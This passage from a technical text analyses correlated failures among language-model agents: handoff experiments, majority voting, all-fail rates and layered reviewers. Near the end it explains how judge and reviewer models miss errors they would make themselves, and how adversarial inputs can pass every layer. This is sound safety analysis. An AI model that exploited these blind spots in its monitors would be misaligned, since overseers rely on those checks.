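Bhardwaj and colleagues tested directly whether a shared model makes agents fail together. They ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to a second, and varied only the second agent's model. The first agent always used Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The second used the same model, Mistral's smaller Ministral 8B, or Google's Gemma 3 12B, with 6,000 missions for each.

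The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as working out an order total, applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a limit. Ordinary code scored each agent against a fixed answer, so errors in a language model's judgment could not affect the scores. Bhardwaj and colleagues had preregistered the experiment, fixing the hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before they collected the results.

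| | Same model | Different model, same vendor | Different model, different vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 2,177 | 2,289 | 1,987 |
| Only the first agent fails | 189 | 66 | 289 |
| Only the second agent fails | 52 | 757 | 225 |
| Neither fails | 3,582 | 2,888 | 3,499 |
| Overlap | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| Phi | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Log odds ratio | 6.66 | 4.88 | 4.67 |
| Joint failure rate | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
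| Joint failure rate if independent | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |

Two copies of one model failed together on 36.3% of missions, about two and a half times the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the association by every measure. Changing the vendor as well made no consistent further difference. The agents from different vendors seem more closely associated than the two different Mistral models when measured by overlap and phi. This is the same reversal seen with the unequal filters, and it occurs because Ministral 8B failed on 51% of missions, often alone, which lowers both statistics for the Mistral pair. The log odds ratio puts the two conditions in the opposite order, but the difference of 0.21 is within sampling error (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55).

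Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that association would fall from the same model to the same vendor, and again from the same vendor to a different vendor. They report that the second prediction failed. They also disclose that they chose to emphasise the log odds ratio only after seeing the results. The main finding doesn't depend on that choice, because the same-model pair is also the most strongly associated under the statistic they had registered, a form of Kendall's tau equal to twice the covariance.

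A lower association between components' failures doesn't always mean they fail together less often. The pair with the smaller Mistral model had a lower association than the two identical copies, but it failed together slightly more often because the smaller model was worse at the task.

The 90% overlap probably overstates how far two copies share blind spots, because the second agent worked from the first agent's output. In a smaller follow-up, Grok 4.5, a much stronger model from another company, replaced the first agent and failed on only 1.7% of missions. The second agent was still Mistral Small, but its failure rate fell to 5.9%, from 37.2% when it followed another copy of itself. Most of its failures in the main experiment therefore seem to have come from the work it received.

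Cleaner evidence comes from a secondary test in which three agents worked on each mission without seeing one another's output. Two copies of Mistral Small still had an overlap of 83%. Replacing one of them with a different model reduced the overlap to about 62% or 64%, depending on the model. Two of the three agents were copies of Mistral Small in every condition, so that pair served as a control. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the pair across conditions in fifteen ways and found no significant difference, so a change in the tasks or the servers is unlikely to have caused the drop for the other pair.

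Even the different models failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some of this could come from conditions all the agents shared. For instance, every answer was limited to 160 tokens, which might make any model fail a task that needs more. The missions also came from only six task generators. If two of those produced tasks that no model could do and the other four produced easy ones, every agent would fail on the same third of missions.

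The exact figures may not apply to other systems, because the models were small and failed on more than a third of their missions, and the experiment tried only one alternative model from each vendor. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a better or worse one. Still, it establishes fairly well that a second copy of the same model provided less independent checking than a different model did.

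### Opposite effects on chains and backups

The same data give a very different result if the two agents form a chain, so that the system fails when either one does. At least one of the two identical copies failed on 40.3% of missions, whereas multiplying their success rates, which assumes independent failures, predicts a failure rate of 61.9%.

For two components with failure rates p₁ and p₂, let c be the covariance of their failures. Then

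P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + c

P(at least one fails) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ − c

In this experiment c is 21.6 percentage points, which raises the joint failure rate from 14.6% to 36.3% and lowers the rate of at least one failure by the same amount. Dependence leaves the total number of errors unchanged, but more of them occur on the same missions, so more missions have none.

Bhardwaj and colleagues advise against ever multiplying the reliabilities of components that share a model. This is right for redundant components. For a chain, however, their Proposition 4.1 shows that the product understates reliability when dependence is positive, so a developer who multiplies will overestimate the failure rate. This errs on the side of safety, but an error of 21.6 points could lead a company to reject a good system.

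The chain rule gives the exact answer. The first agent succeeded on 60.6% of missions, and after a success the second agent succeeded 98.6% of the time. The product is 59.7%, which leaves 40.3% failures. The predicted failure rate of 61.9% was too high because it used the second agent's overall failure rate of 37.2%, which includes missions where the first agent had already failed, instead of its 1.4% failure rate after the first agent succeeded.

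Li proves a version of this result for any number of components. It requires the failures to be associated, a technical condition stronger than positive correlation. Write Zᵢ = 1 if component i fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failures are associated if Cov(f(Z), g(Z)) ≥ 0 for every pair of functions f and g that never decrease when another component fails. In that case

P(at least one fails) ≤ 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ)

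P(all fail) ≥ p₁ × … × pₙ

Li illustrates this with two stages that each fail 5% of the time and whose failures have a correlation of 0.298. As a chain, they fail on 8.3% of requests instead of the 9.75% that independence predicts. As backups for each other, they fail on 1.67%, nearly seven times the 0.25% that independence predicts.

With three or more components, checking that every pair is positively correlated isn't enough. Li constructs two cases in which each of three components fails half the time and any two fail together 27% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected if they were independent.

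| Number of components that fail | Case 1 | Case 2 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 4% | 12.5% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 69% | 37.5% |
| Exactly two | 69% | 0% | 37.5% |
| All three | 4% | 27% | 12.5% |

A chain fails on 73% of requests in case 1 and 96% in case 2, compared with 87.5% if the components failed independently. The chain in case 2 therefore fails more often than it would under independence, even though every pair of components is positively correlated. The analyst has to count how often all three fail together, or use a bound that allows for this uncertainty, such as the one Bhardwaj and colleagues derive.

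This problem arises when different requests are hard for different components. The Eckhardt–Lee model avoids it because every component's failure rate rises with a single measure of difficulty and nothing else links the failures, so they are always associated.

Both effects apply to the refund system, because its three stages form a chain and the reviewer is their backup. If the stages fail independently, they spoil 8.74% of orders, and a reviewer that misses 20% of those lets through 1.7% of all orders with errors. Suppose that running everything on one model concentrates the stage errors on 5% of orders, but the reviewer misses 60% of those because the same messages are hard for it. Then 3% of all orders go out faulty, so the system as a whole is worse even though the stages spoil fewer orders.

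### Different models, similar mistakes

If a second copy of the same model is a poor backup, the obvious remedy is a different model, but how much this helps depends on how different the available models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models using two sets of published answers to multiple-choice questions. One set covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other covered 349 models and 12,032 questions.

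Kim, Garg and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the smaller set of models this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In the larger set it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models, so an analyst can't rely on product names to find out what components share.

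Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points in the larger set and 2.2 in the smaller. A shared architecture added another 7.6 points in the larger set, the only one with architecture data. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies, which weakens the case for combining several of the best models.

Some of this agreement isn't evidence of a common flaw. Wrong answers are rarely equally tempting. If one wrong option attracts 70% of the people who miss a question and the other two attract 15% each, two independent guessers who both miss it will agree 53.5% of the time. Errors in the answer key can also make accurate models appear to fail together, because they all give the correct answer and the scorer records it as a shared mistake. This might explain part of the pattern among the best models.

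This measure also differs from the joint failure rate because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, and so leaves out how often that happens. It matters most when a system compares answers, since two models that make the same mistake will appear to confirm each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues showed this by using some models to grade others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. They tended to overrate models from their own company the most.

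Li's experiment on network attacks suggests that sharing a model doesn't always make failures more correlated. Li ran the two stages with the same model, with two different models, and with the second stage's results shuffled so that the two stages' results no longer came from the same traffic. On one dataset, the correlation between failures was 0.51 with the same model, 0.51 with different models and 0.01 after shuffling. The failures coincided because some traffic was hard at both stages, whichever model handled it. On the other dataset, the correlation was close to zero in all three cases.

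Li's study and Bhardwaj and colleagues' study tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Li's stages did different jobs, and each had additional training for its own. The independent agents in Bhardwaj and colleagues' secondary tests did the same job with identical models. A shared model would plausibly matter more there, since a backup that does the same task in the same way has the most opportunities to repeat a mistake. Li also defined failure specifically as the correct label being missing from a stage's set of plausible labels.

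### What adjusting for difficulty does and doesn't excuse

Models may fail together because some requests are hard or because of something in the models themselves. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) tries to separate these explanations using 395 models and 27,842 test questions. The typical pair of models failed together far more often than their separate failure rates would suggest. The median score was 0.498, on a scale where zero means no more often than chance.

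Zinner then fitted a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability that model m answers question i correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(sₘ − bᵢ)))

Here sₘ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. After he accounted for all three, the median correlation between the remaining errors was close to zero (−0.018). In a second test, ten models answered 1,500 new questions, and a small positive dependence remained between models from different families (0.068, interval 0.039 to 0.093).

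These results need some caution because the study is self-published and the data released with it don't allow anyone to repeat the analysis from the models' original answers. Only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to compare. Some pairs could also be strongly dependent even though the median is near zero. Still, the main finding agrees with Li's and is what we would expect from the Eckhardt–Lee model.

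Models' failures can be uncorrelated among requests of similar difficulty and still coincide more often overall than they would if they were independent. In the earlier example of two readers, the correlation is zero once the messages are split into easy and hard, yet both readers fail on 0.97% of messages, compared with the 0.16% expected under independence. A refund sent to a stranger does the same harm whether the message was easy or hard. When calculating the failure rate of a redundant system, the analyst should therefore use the joint failure rate before any adjustment for difficulty, or calculate the system's rate separately for easy and hard requests and then combine the results.

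The adjustment can also hide a weakness that most models share, because it estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If most models learned the same false claim from the same web pages, they will all fail on questions about it, and the statistical model will classify those questions as hard. Zinner's result is therefore evidence against hidden links between particular pairs of models, but not against a weakness that nearly all of them share.

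It also doesn't cover errors that enter from outside. Zinner also gave groups of models the same misleading input. A severe conflict between instructions multiplied their joint failures by 4.3. Shared false evidence had a modest effect in an older group of models, and in a newer group the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. He designed the conflict as a stress test, so the result is weak evidence of how often such failures occur in normal use. But it shows that one bad prompt can make several models fail together, even if their errors are otherwise nearly independent.

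The adjustment helps in choosing a remedy. If the refund company's two readers fail together mostly on messages without an order number, a third model would probably fail on those messages too, so the company would do better to ask the customer for the number. If they instead fail together on ordinary messages that other models read correctly, replacing one of the readers is more likely to work.

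## Redundant components and majority votes

Stage A misreads 4% of refund messages. Suppose the company runs three copies of it on every message and keeps the record that at least two of them produce. The standard formula for such a vote predicts a large improvement, but it assumes that the copies fail independently, and copies of one model usually don't.

### The k-of-n formula and Condorcet's theorem

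The k-of-n formula given earlier assumes that n components fail independently, each on a fraction p of requests. Its term for each j from k to n is the probability that a particular set of j components is right and the rest are wrong, (1 − p)ʲpⁿ⁻ʲ, multiplied by the number of such sets, C(n, j).

With three copies of stage A, exactly two are wrong on 3 × 0.04² × 0.96 = 0.461% of messages, and all three are wrong on 0.04³ = 0.006%. The vote therefore fails on 0.47% of messages, less than an eighth of a single copy's 4% rate.

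The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that one of two options is right, that voters decide independently, and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. A larger group (with an odd number of voters) is then more likely to reach the right decision, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

To see why, add two voters to a group of 2m + 1. They can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote. They rescue a wrong decision if both are right, and they spoil a right one if both are wrong. The difference between these two probabilities is

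C(2m + 1, m) × (p(1 − p))ᵐ⁺¹ × (1 − 2p)

This difference is positive whenever p is below one half. For stage A, going from one copy to three cuts the failure rate by 3.5 percentage points, and going from three to five cuts it by another 0.4, to 0.06%. If p is above one half, the difference is negative and adding voters makes failure more likely. The majority of nine independent voters is right 73% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only 27% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

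A model that is right 96% of the time overall can still be wrong more often than not on particular messages. On those messages, adding copies to a majority vote makes a wrong result more likely. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) show in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* that as copies of one model are added, the vote on each question settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. They tested 13 models with up to 30 copies. On a set of school maths problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time on average and a vote among five copies was right 34.1% of the time, although at least one of 30 copies was right 54.4% of the time.

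### A shared cause and a fallible vote counter

Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for shared failures. The common-cause fraction, c, is the share of a component's failures that also defeats its redundant partners. All the copies then fail together on a fraction cp of requests. On the remaining requests they fail independently, at a rate q that keeps each copy's overall failure rate at p:

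q = (p − cp) / (1 − cp)

P(vote fails) = cp + (1 − cp) × V(q)

Here V(q) is the failure rate of a majority vote when the copies fail independently, which for three copies is 3q² − 2q³. If a tenth of stage A's failures have a shared cause, all three copies fail together on 0.4% of messages. Independent failures add about 0.38%, for a total of 0.78%.

The vote also needs something to count it. One copy may describe the item as "blue jacket, size M" and another as "jacket (M, blue)", and the system has to decide whether they agree. If the counting step ruins the record on a fraction v of messages, the failure rate becomes

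v + (1 − v) × P(vote fails)

| Common-cause fraction | Three copies | Five copies | Very many copies | Three copies, counter fails on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47% | 0.06% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.78% | 0.44% | 0.40% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |

Adding copies can't reduce the failure rate below cp, or below v if the counter can fail. With a common-cause fraction of 0.5, three copies give nearly all of the possible improvement. If the copies always fail together, voting is less reliable than using a single copy because the counter adds its own errors. Even if the copies fail independently, voting helps only if the counter fails on less than about 3.5% of messages. Ordinary code can compare order numbers almost perfectly, so counter errors are mainly a risk in fields where a model has to judge whether two phrases mean the same thing.

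### What an effective number of votes measures

Many studies summarise dependence by saying how many independent voters a panel is worth. The formula comes from survey statistics. If n judges' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Independent judges would have a variance of σ² divided by their number, so the panel is as precise as

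n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However large the panel, this effective number stays below 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

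The effective number of independent judges is useful when measuring an average. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes a panel of ten judge models with an average error correlation of 0.206. Their average vote had the same variance as that of about 3.5 independent judges, so treating all ten votes as independent understated the variance by a factor of 2.85. In repeated samples of 100 comparisons, a test that treated the votes as independent reported a significant result 79% of the time, while a test that counted each comparison once did so 52% of the time.

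But a majority vote fails when more than half of the voters are wrong on the same request, and the variance doesn't determine how often that happens. The table below shows three ways copies of stage A might fail. In all three, each copy fails on 4% of messages, any two fail together on 0.97%, and the correlation is 0.21. Three copies are therefore equivalent to 2.1 independent readers in every row, and 25 copies to 4.1.

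| How the failures arise | Vote of 3 fails | Vote of 25 fails | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared cause defeats every copy on 0.87% of messages; other failures are independent | 1.2% | 0.87% | 0.87% |
| Each copy misreads 10% of messages 31% of the time, and the rest 1% of the time | 2.3% | 0.23% | 0% |
| Each copy misreads 2% of messages 67% of the time, and the rest 2.7% of the time | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2% |

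In the second row, each copy usually reads even the hard messages correctly, so with enough copies the correct readings will outvote the errors. In the third, each copy usually misreads the hard messages, so extra copies make the vote slightly worse. Any formula based on the correlation alone would give the same result for both rows.

The correlation does limit the possibilities. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, prove that if copies fail independently once the request is fixed, a vote among very many of them fails on at most

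ρp(1 − p) / (ρp(1 − p) + (½ − p)²)

of requests, provided that p is below one half. For stage A, this gives a range from 0 to 3.7%, which is barely an improvement on knowing that one copy fails 4% of the time.

Kohli's results show the same problem. The effective number was between 2.2 and 2.5 on all three main datasets, but the vote's accuracy fell short of the prediction for independent judges by 22, 14 and 7.6 percentage points.

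The formula also doesn't account for errors that push every answer in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič had models estimate quantities in fields such as physics and geography, and averaged the estimates instead of voting. All the copies of a model shared systematic errors on individual questions, and these errors accounted for about 87% of the squared error. Averaging reduced the typical error by only about 6%.

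### When every model is wrong

A more direct measure is the all-fail rate, which is how often every component is wrong. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that this rate limits the accuracy of many kinds of system. If the final output is always one of the models' own answers, it must be wrong whenever they all are, so the system's accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the all-fail rate. This limit applies to routers, which send each request to one model; votes, which pick the most popular answer; and cascades, which try a cheap model first and move to a stronger one if necessary. It doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer from the models' attempts, since the new answer could be right even if every attempt was wrong.

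The largest possible gain over the best single model follows directly:

largest gain = failure rate of the best model − all-fail rate

Chen measured this on 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. On 330 competition maths problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, the best model failed 16.4% of the time, and all 67 models failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. Choosing a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one would have raised accuracy 11.2 percentage points above the best model's.

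Most studies report correlations between pairs of models, but Chen found that these can't in general predict the 5.2%. Li's two cases in the previous section had identical results for every pair of components, yet all three components failed together on 4% of requests in one case and 27% in the other. Chen proves that the same ambiguity exists for any pool of three or more models.

Chen fitted a common statistical model, the Gaussian copula, to how often pairs of language models failed together. It predicted less than half the observed all-fail rate, which is how often every model fails on the same problem. In the copula, each language model has a hidden score on every problem and fails when that score is too low. In the simplest version, part of the score is common to all models and the rest is specific to each. This version predicted an all-fail rate of 2.1%, and a version with a separate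 correlation for every pair predicted 2.3%.

The formula requires the correlation between the hidden scores, which averaged 0.78. The correlation between the right-or-wrong results averaged 0.53, and using that figure instead predicts an all-fail rate of only 0.16% and makes the shortfall look 32-fold. Chen reports making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

The underestimate also grew with the size of the pool. It was absent for pairs, which the model fits by design, and reached a factor of 2.5 for all 67. A small group of problems that defeat every model would explain this. If a fraction h of problems is hopeless for all m models and each model fails independently on the others with probability a, the all-fail rate is

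h + (1 − h) × aᵐ

The second term shrinks quickly as models are added, but h remains. In the Gaussian model, by contrast, the all-fail rate eventually falls to zero.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimate rests on only 17 problems. The 95% interval for the all-fail rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, and Chen's 90% interval for the underestimate is 1.7-fold to 3.4-fold. A test on 63 programming problems found a similar gap, with all 18 models failing on 5. Errors in the answer key could explain some of these failures.

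The all-fail rate also depends on the format of the questions. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, no question defeated all 52 models. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, every model failed on the same ten, or 12.7%. With four options and dozens of models, at least one is likely to pick the right letter by luck. The refund company's stage A has to write out an order number without being given options, so a multiple-choice test would probably understate its all-fail rate.

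### Votes and the best single model

A majority vote can also be less accurate than one of its members. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong votes tended to reinforce one another.

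Majority voting did better than an average model, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it doesn't help. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them. It lost to Gemini, the best model, partly because it gave Gemini the same weight as a model that was right on only 57.7% of the questions.

Manrique and colleagues also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of questions. The 98.4% is the highest score that choosing one model's answer to each question could reach on this test, but it is weak evidence of knowledge that a better voting rule could recover. Every model missed the same five questions, but not all five show a shared gap in legal knowledge. One depended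 on a document that the models didn't have, and Manrique and colleagues classify another as ambiguous.

Kohli's panel of nine did no better against its best member. It was 0.2 points ahead on one dataset, which is within the margin of error, and 6.5 and 2.5 points behind on the other two. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the independence prediction. Comparing the panel with its best member is somewhat unfair to voting because Kohli identified that member from the same results. Different models led on the first two datasets, so someone who had to choose one in advance might have chosen badly.

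Chen compared the majority vote of each of the 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models with that trio's best model. On average, the vote was 10 points worse on a hard test and 2 points worse on an easier one, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. But when the models were about equally good, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points on the hard test. On maths problems, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant.

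### When voting works

Voting works much better if wrong answers differ. Suppose a component is right only 40% of the time, but its wrong answers never match. Among five independent copies, at least three are right 32% of the time. If the system instead accepts the most common answer, two right answers are enough, and it succeeds 66% of the time. Copies of stage A that misread a blurred order number might produce several different numbers, whereas copies that misunderstand "the second one" are likely to choose the same wrong item. With only three copies, scattered errors may leave no two records that match, but the company can then send the message to a clerk.

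Voting on small pieces of the work also helps. Suppose stage A fills in four fields and misreads each independently on about 1% of messages, so 4% of records contain an error. A vote among three copies on whole records fails 0.47% of the time if the copies are independent. Voting on each field separately reduces this to 0.12%, because when two copies misread different fields, the two correct readings of each field still outvote the wrong one.

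*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this idea much further. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system called a model repeatedly until one answer was ahead by a fixed number of votes, d.

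To find how often this picks the wrong move, assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers are the same. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer d ahead, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer d ahead, and its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ. These are therefore the odds in favour of the right answer, and

P(wrong answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ)

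If each answer is wrong 1% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes leaves an error rate of about one in a million per move, and the chance of completing the whole puzzle is 34%. Requiring a lead of four cuts the error rate per move by a factor of 99, which raises the chance of completing the puzzle to 99%.

Meyerson and colleagues' system completed the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models that don't reason at length before answering. It also discarded badly formatted answers, on the theory that a model that gets the format wrong has probably made other mistakes. Voting on longer stretches of moves would have taken far more computation, because the answers must match exactly and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the stretch's length.

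The result depends on three assumptions that many tasks don't meet:

- someone has divided the task into steps in advance
- repeated answers to a step are independent
- on every step, no wrong answer is more likely than the right one

If the third fails on even one of the million steps, the vote will probably choose the wrong answer there and ruin the run. The second is just as strict. At a 1% error rate, even if just one error in a thousand had a cause shared by all the answers, the run would still contain about ten errors that no vote could remove. The success therefore shows that shared errors were extremely rare on this task. That is plausible for a puzzle whose moves follow a simple pattern, but there is little reason to expect it for refund messages.

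A system can also examine why agents' answers differ instead of counting votes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, arranged several agents' reasoning in a tree and had another model compare the evidence where the agents diverged. This beat majority voting by about 3 points on average across four benchmarks. On school maths problems where at least one agent was right but the majority was wrong, so a majority vote would always fail, it found the right answer 65% of the time. The method relies on disagreement, so it doesn't help when every agent makes the same mistake.

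### More copies or more thinking

A fair test of voting should give a single agent the same budget as all the copies together. Anchan and Sen compare a vote among N copies, each with a thinking budget of b, to one agent with a budget of N × b. As N grows, the vote's failure rate approaches the share of requests on which a copy is usually wrong. The single agent's failure rate approaches the rate of errors that remain however long it thinks. With a large enough budget, the option with the lower limit fails less often.

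Suppose stage A's error rate would fall from 4% to 1.5% if it could think for as long as it needed. With a common-cause fraction of 0.1, a large vote fails on 0.4% of messages, so the company should buy more copies. With a fraction of 0.5, even a large vote fails on at least 2%, so the company should let one copy think for longer. The two options break even at a common-cause fraction of 1.5/4, or 0.375. Anchan and Sen's experiments tested the part of their model that concerns hand-offs between agents, so they don't confirm this comparison.

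Fortuna and Bertalanič found that, on the school maths problems, a vote among five copies was no more accurate than a single copy, but giving one agent five times as many tokens raised its accuracy by 12.4 points. They told the models to state the answer before explaining it, which left unusually large room for extra thinking to improve accuracy. Models that already reason at length would probably gain less from extra tokens.

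They also let agents read one another's answers and revise their own. Accuracy on the same problems rose by 26.5 points with one other agent and by 26.6 points with 29. The other 28 agents added only 0.1 points, so almost all of the benefit came from having another attempt.

### Choosing the copies, the models and the threshold

To choose the number of copies, the refund company can run five on a few thousand messages and compare the failure rates with one copy, a vote of three and a vote of five. If the failure rate barely changes between three and five, the remaining failures probably have a shared cause, and the money is better spent on a different model or on asking customers for missing details. If the rate is still falling quickly, more copies may be worthwhile.

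To choose between models, the company needs their results on the same messages. If failures were independent, the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate models, as Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove for yes-or-no questions in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. When failures are dependent, a less accurate model can be the better addition if it is right where the others are wrong. Their method builds a panel one model at a time, each time adding the model that provides the most new information about the right answer. On three datasets, panels built this way did better than panels of the most accurate models.

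For a small pool, the company can calculate the vote's failure rate for every possible trio directly from the scored results, without using the theory. It should then test the best trio on new messages, since the top score among 455 trios will be partly due to luck. The comparison should include the best single model.

Repeated answers from one model usually make a poor panel. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject a claim, a maths solution, a program or an answer. Repeated votes by the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 on a hidden scale like Chen's, and a majority of three such votes was hardly better than a single vote. The average correlation between open models from different families was about 0.6. In the simplest Gaussian model, if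 each voter is wrong 20% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 would leave the majority wrong 13.9% of the time even with infinitely many voters.

A majority is also not always the right threshold. Suppose three copies of the refund reviewer vote on each payment order, and each approves 20% of faulty orders and rejects 10% of sound ones:

| Approvals needed | Sound orders rejected | Faulty orders approved, independent | Faulty orders approved, half of wrong approvals shared |
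|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 48.8% | 36.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 3 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.8% | 10.1% |

Li and Hai compare thresholds by the loss

share of good items rejected + κ × share of bad items approved

where κ is the cost of approving all the bad items divided by the cost of rejecting all the good ones. In the refund system, 8.74% of orders are faulty before review. If the reviewers' wrong approvals are independent, requiring all three to approve is better than a majority once sending a faulty order costs more than about 26 times as much as holding up a sound one. If half of the wrong approvals have a shared cause, unanimity offers much less protection, and the cost ratio has to exceed about 86.

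Li and Hai tested how much such calculations help by estimating error rates on half of their items and choosing thresholds for the other half. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 for a simple majority. Choosing the threshold according to the losses from errors, while assuming independence, reduced this to 52.50, and including the measured dependence reduced it to 50.77. The last two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, but more than four-fifths of the total improvement came from taking the losses from errors into account. The test items came from the same four benchmarks as the data used for fitting, so the gain may be smaller on new kinds of request.

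## Layered safeguards and reviewers

In the last section, the copies of the reviewer all voted on the same payment order at once. Safeguards more often work one after another. For example, a filter screens the request, a reviewer model checks the result, and a person decides whether to approve what is left. Each layer can stop the same hazard, so harm occurs only if they all miss it.

### Miss rates among the cases that get through

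Let H be the event that the hazard arises, which here means that an order contains a wrong field, and let Mᵢ be the event that layer i misses it. The chain rule of probability then gives

P(hazard gets through) = P(H) × P(M₁ | H) × P(M₂ | H and M₁) × P(M₃ | H and M₁ and M₂) × …

Each factor after P(H) is a conditional miss rate, the share of hazards that a layer misses among those that got past every earlier layer. The rule is exact no matter how the misses depend on one another. A common shortcut is to replace these conditional rates with the miss rates found by testing each layer separately.

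In the refund system, the shortcut gives 8.74% × 20% = 1.7% faulty orders after review. But testers measured the reviewer's 20% miss rate by planting faults in correct orders. If the reviewer misses 70% of the faults that the stages really make, 8.74% × 70% = 6.1% of orders are faulty after review, three and a half times as many.

Miss rates of 20% on planted faults and 70% on real faults can both be correct for the same reviewer. Suppose two-sevenths of the real faults are slips, such as a dropped digit, and the reviewer misses 20% of these. The other five-sevenths come from misunderstanding unclear messages, and the reviewer misses 90% of these because it misunderstands the same messages. Testers who plant only slips will measure a 20% miss rate, but the rate on real faults is 2/7 × 20% + 5/7 × 90% = 70%.

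Now suppose the company hires a second clerk to read every order that the reviewer approves. This clerk misses 30% of slips and 60% of misunderstandings. On 10,000 requests, the results are:

| | Slips | Misunderstandings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty orders before review | 250 | 624 | 874 |
| Reviewer misses | 50 | 562 | 612 |
| Second clerk also misses | 15 | 337 | 352 |

About 3.5% of orders go out wrong. Multiplying the rates for planted slips gives 8.74% × 20% × 30% = 0.5%, a seventh of the true figure. Testing each layer separately on real faults gives a much closer estimate of 3.1%, which is still too low. The clerk would miss 51% of all faulty orders but misses 58% of those that reach the clerk, because the reviewer has already removed most of the easy ones.

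If the clerk worked first, the reviewer would miss 78% of the faults it received, and the same 352 orders would go out. A layer's conditional miss rate therefore depends on its place in the sequence, and a high rate doesn't necessarily mean the layer is badly made.

The company can estimate the reviewer's miss rate on real faults without planting artificial ones. It counts the flagged orders that turn out to be wrong, which are the faults the reviewer caught, and estimates how many the reviewer missed by having people check a random sample of approved orders against the original messages. If the reviewer never flags a sound order, a sample of 500 approved orders will contain about 31 faulty ones at a 70% miss rate and about 9 at a 20% miss rate. Average miss rates do not apply to deliberate attacks, because an adversary searches for inputs that pass every layer.

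### Judges that resemble the models they judge

The 70% figure is invented, but there is good evidence that models tend to approve the mistakes they would make themselves, which could produce a figure like this.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judge models mark the written answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions. The judges had no answer key. To measure how similar each judge was to each model, the researchers gave both of them multiple-choice versions of the questions and calculated

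(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is how often two models would choose the same option, given the probabilities they assign to each option. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 65.3% of them. If they agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.28.

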